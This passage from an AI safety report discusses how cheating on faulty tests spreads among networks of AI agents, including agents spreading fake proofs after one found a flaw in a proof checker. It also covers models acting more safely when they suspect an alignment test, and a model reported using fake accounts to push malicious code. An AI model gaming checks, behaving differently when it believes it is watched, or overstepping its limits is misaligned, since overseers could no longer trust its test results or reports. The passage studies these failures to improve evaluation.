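Cheating carried over to a new problem only under some conditions. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem in 70% of cases if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

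A training set of tasks for single agents leaves out the graded work of others. Adding it would be easy in principle, since in these experiments it took one extra file. But what the file contains depends on how the agents behave, so the deployment distribution depends on the trained model, as it does with traffic forecasts. In the networks, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. If a share $c$ of agents cheats in one round, and neighbours cheat independently, the expected share in the next round is

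$$c' = 0.02 + 0.42\,\big(1 - (1-c)^6\big).$$

Under the formula, the share starts at 2%, which is all that a test without cheating neighbours would show, then rises to 7%, 16%, 30% and 39% before settling at about 42%. In the real networks it rose more slowly, from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The formula doesn't account for the 64 agents in those networks that the experimenter had set to be honest.

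Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came before a cheat had been accepted. In the networks, cheating reached 12% with warnings and 30% without them. To cover this shift, a trainer would therefore have to vary the messages between agents, the agents' code, and the size and shape of the team. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the same problem more generally, saying that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. Anthropic also reports a lot of uncertainty about how agents interact at scale, so it is doubtful that anyone could have listed the relevant variations in advance.

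Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can spread without either condition. The technology site tbreak reports that 100 agents were working on mathematical conjectures when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Another group of agents audited the fakes, complained and refused to continue, so not every agent in that situation cheated.

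Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest example of good behaviour that persisted. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. Without knowing whether that training included teams, we cannot tell whether good behaviour carried over from single-agent tasks or whether the developer had already widened the uncertainty set to include them. The result may also depend on the task. Vaid cites Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

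### When a model recognizes the test

Opus 5.5 also did well in AISI's experiments, as did other Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, and that this suspicion generally led models not to attack. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from this suspicion or from better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which was responsible.

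A model could appear much safer just by getting better at recognizing tests. Suppose it attacks in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 20% of tests, it will attack in 8% of all tests. If a later version recognizes 90%, it will attack in only 1%, even though its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

The problem extends beyond one company's models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable. If a model can tell the two apart, looking like a test is a feature that stays fixed throughout training, as the coin's position did in CoinRun. To vary it, developers would have to make tests more realistic or draw them from records of real use.

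A model that recognizes a test may behave just as well outside it. It might refuse to attack in both settings for the same reason. A clean test result is compatible with this, but to confirm it, evaluators would need evidence from situations the model takes to be real, and these become harder to construct as models improve.

Models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of an exercise, and OpenAI has found that a small share of its models' work inside the company contains statements that the situation is simulated. A model that is careful in reality but careless in simulations can therefore do real harm by making this mistake. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.
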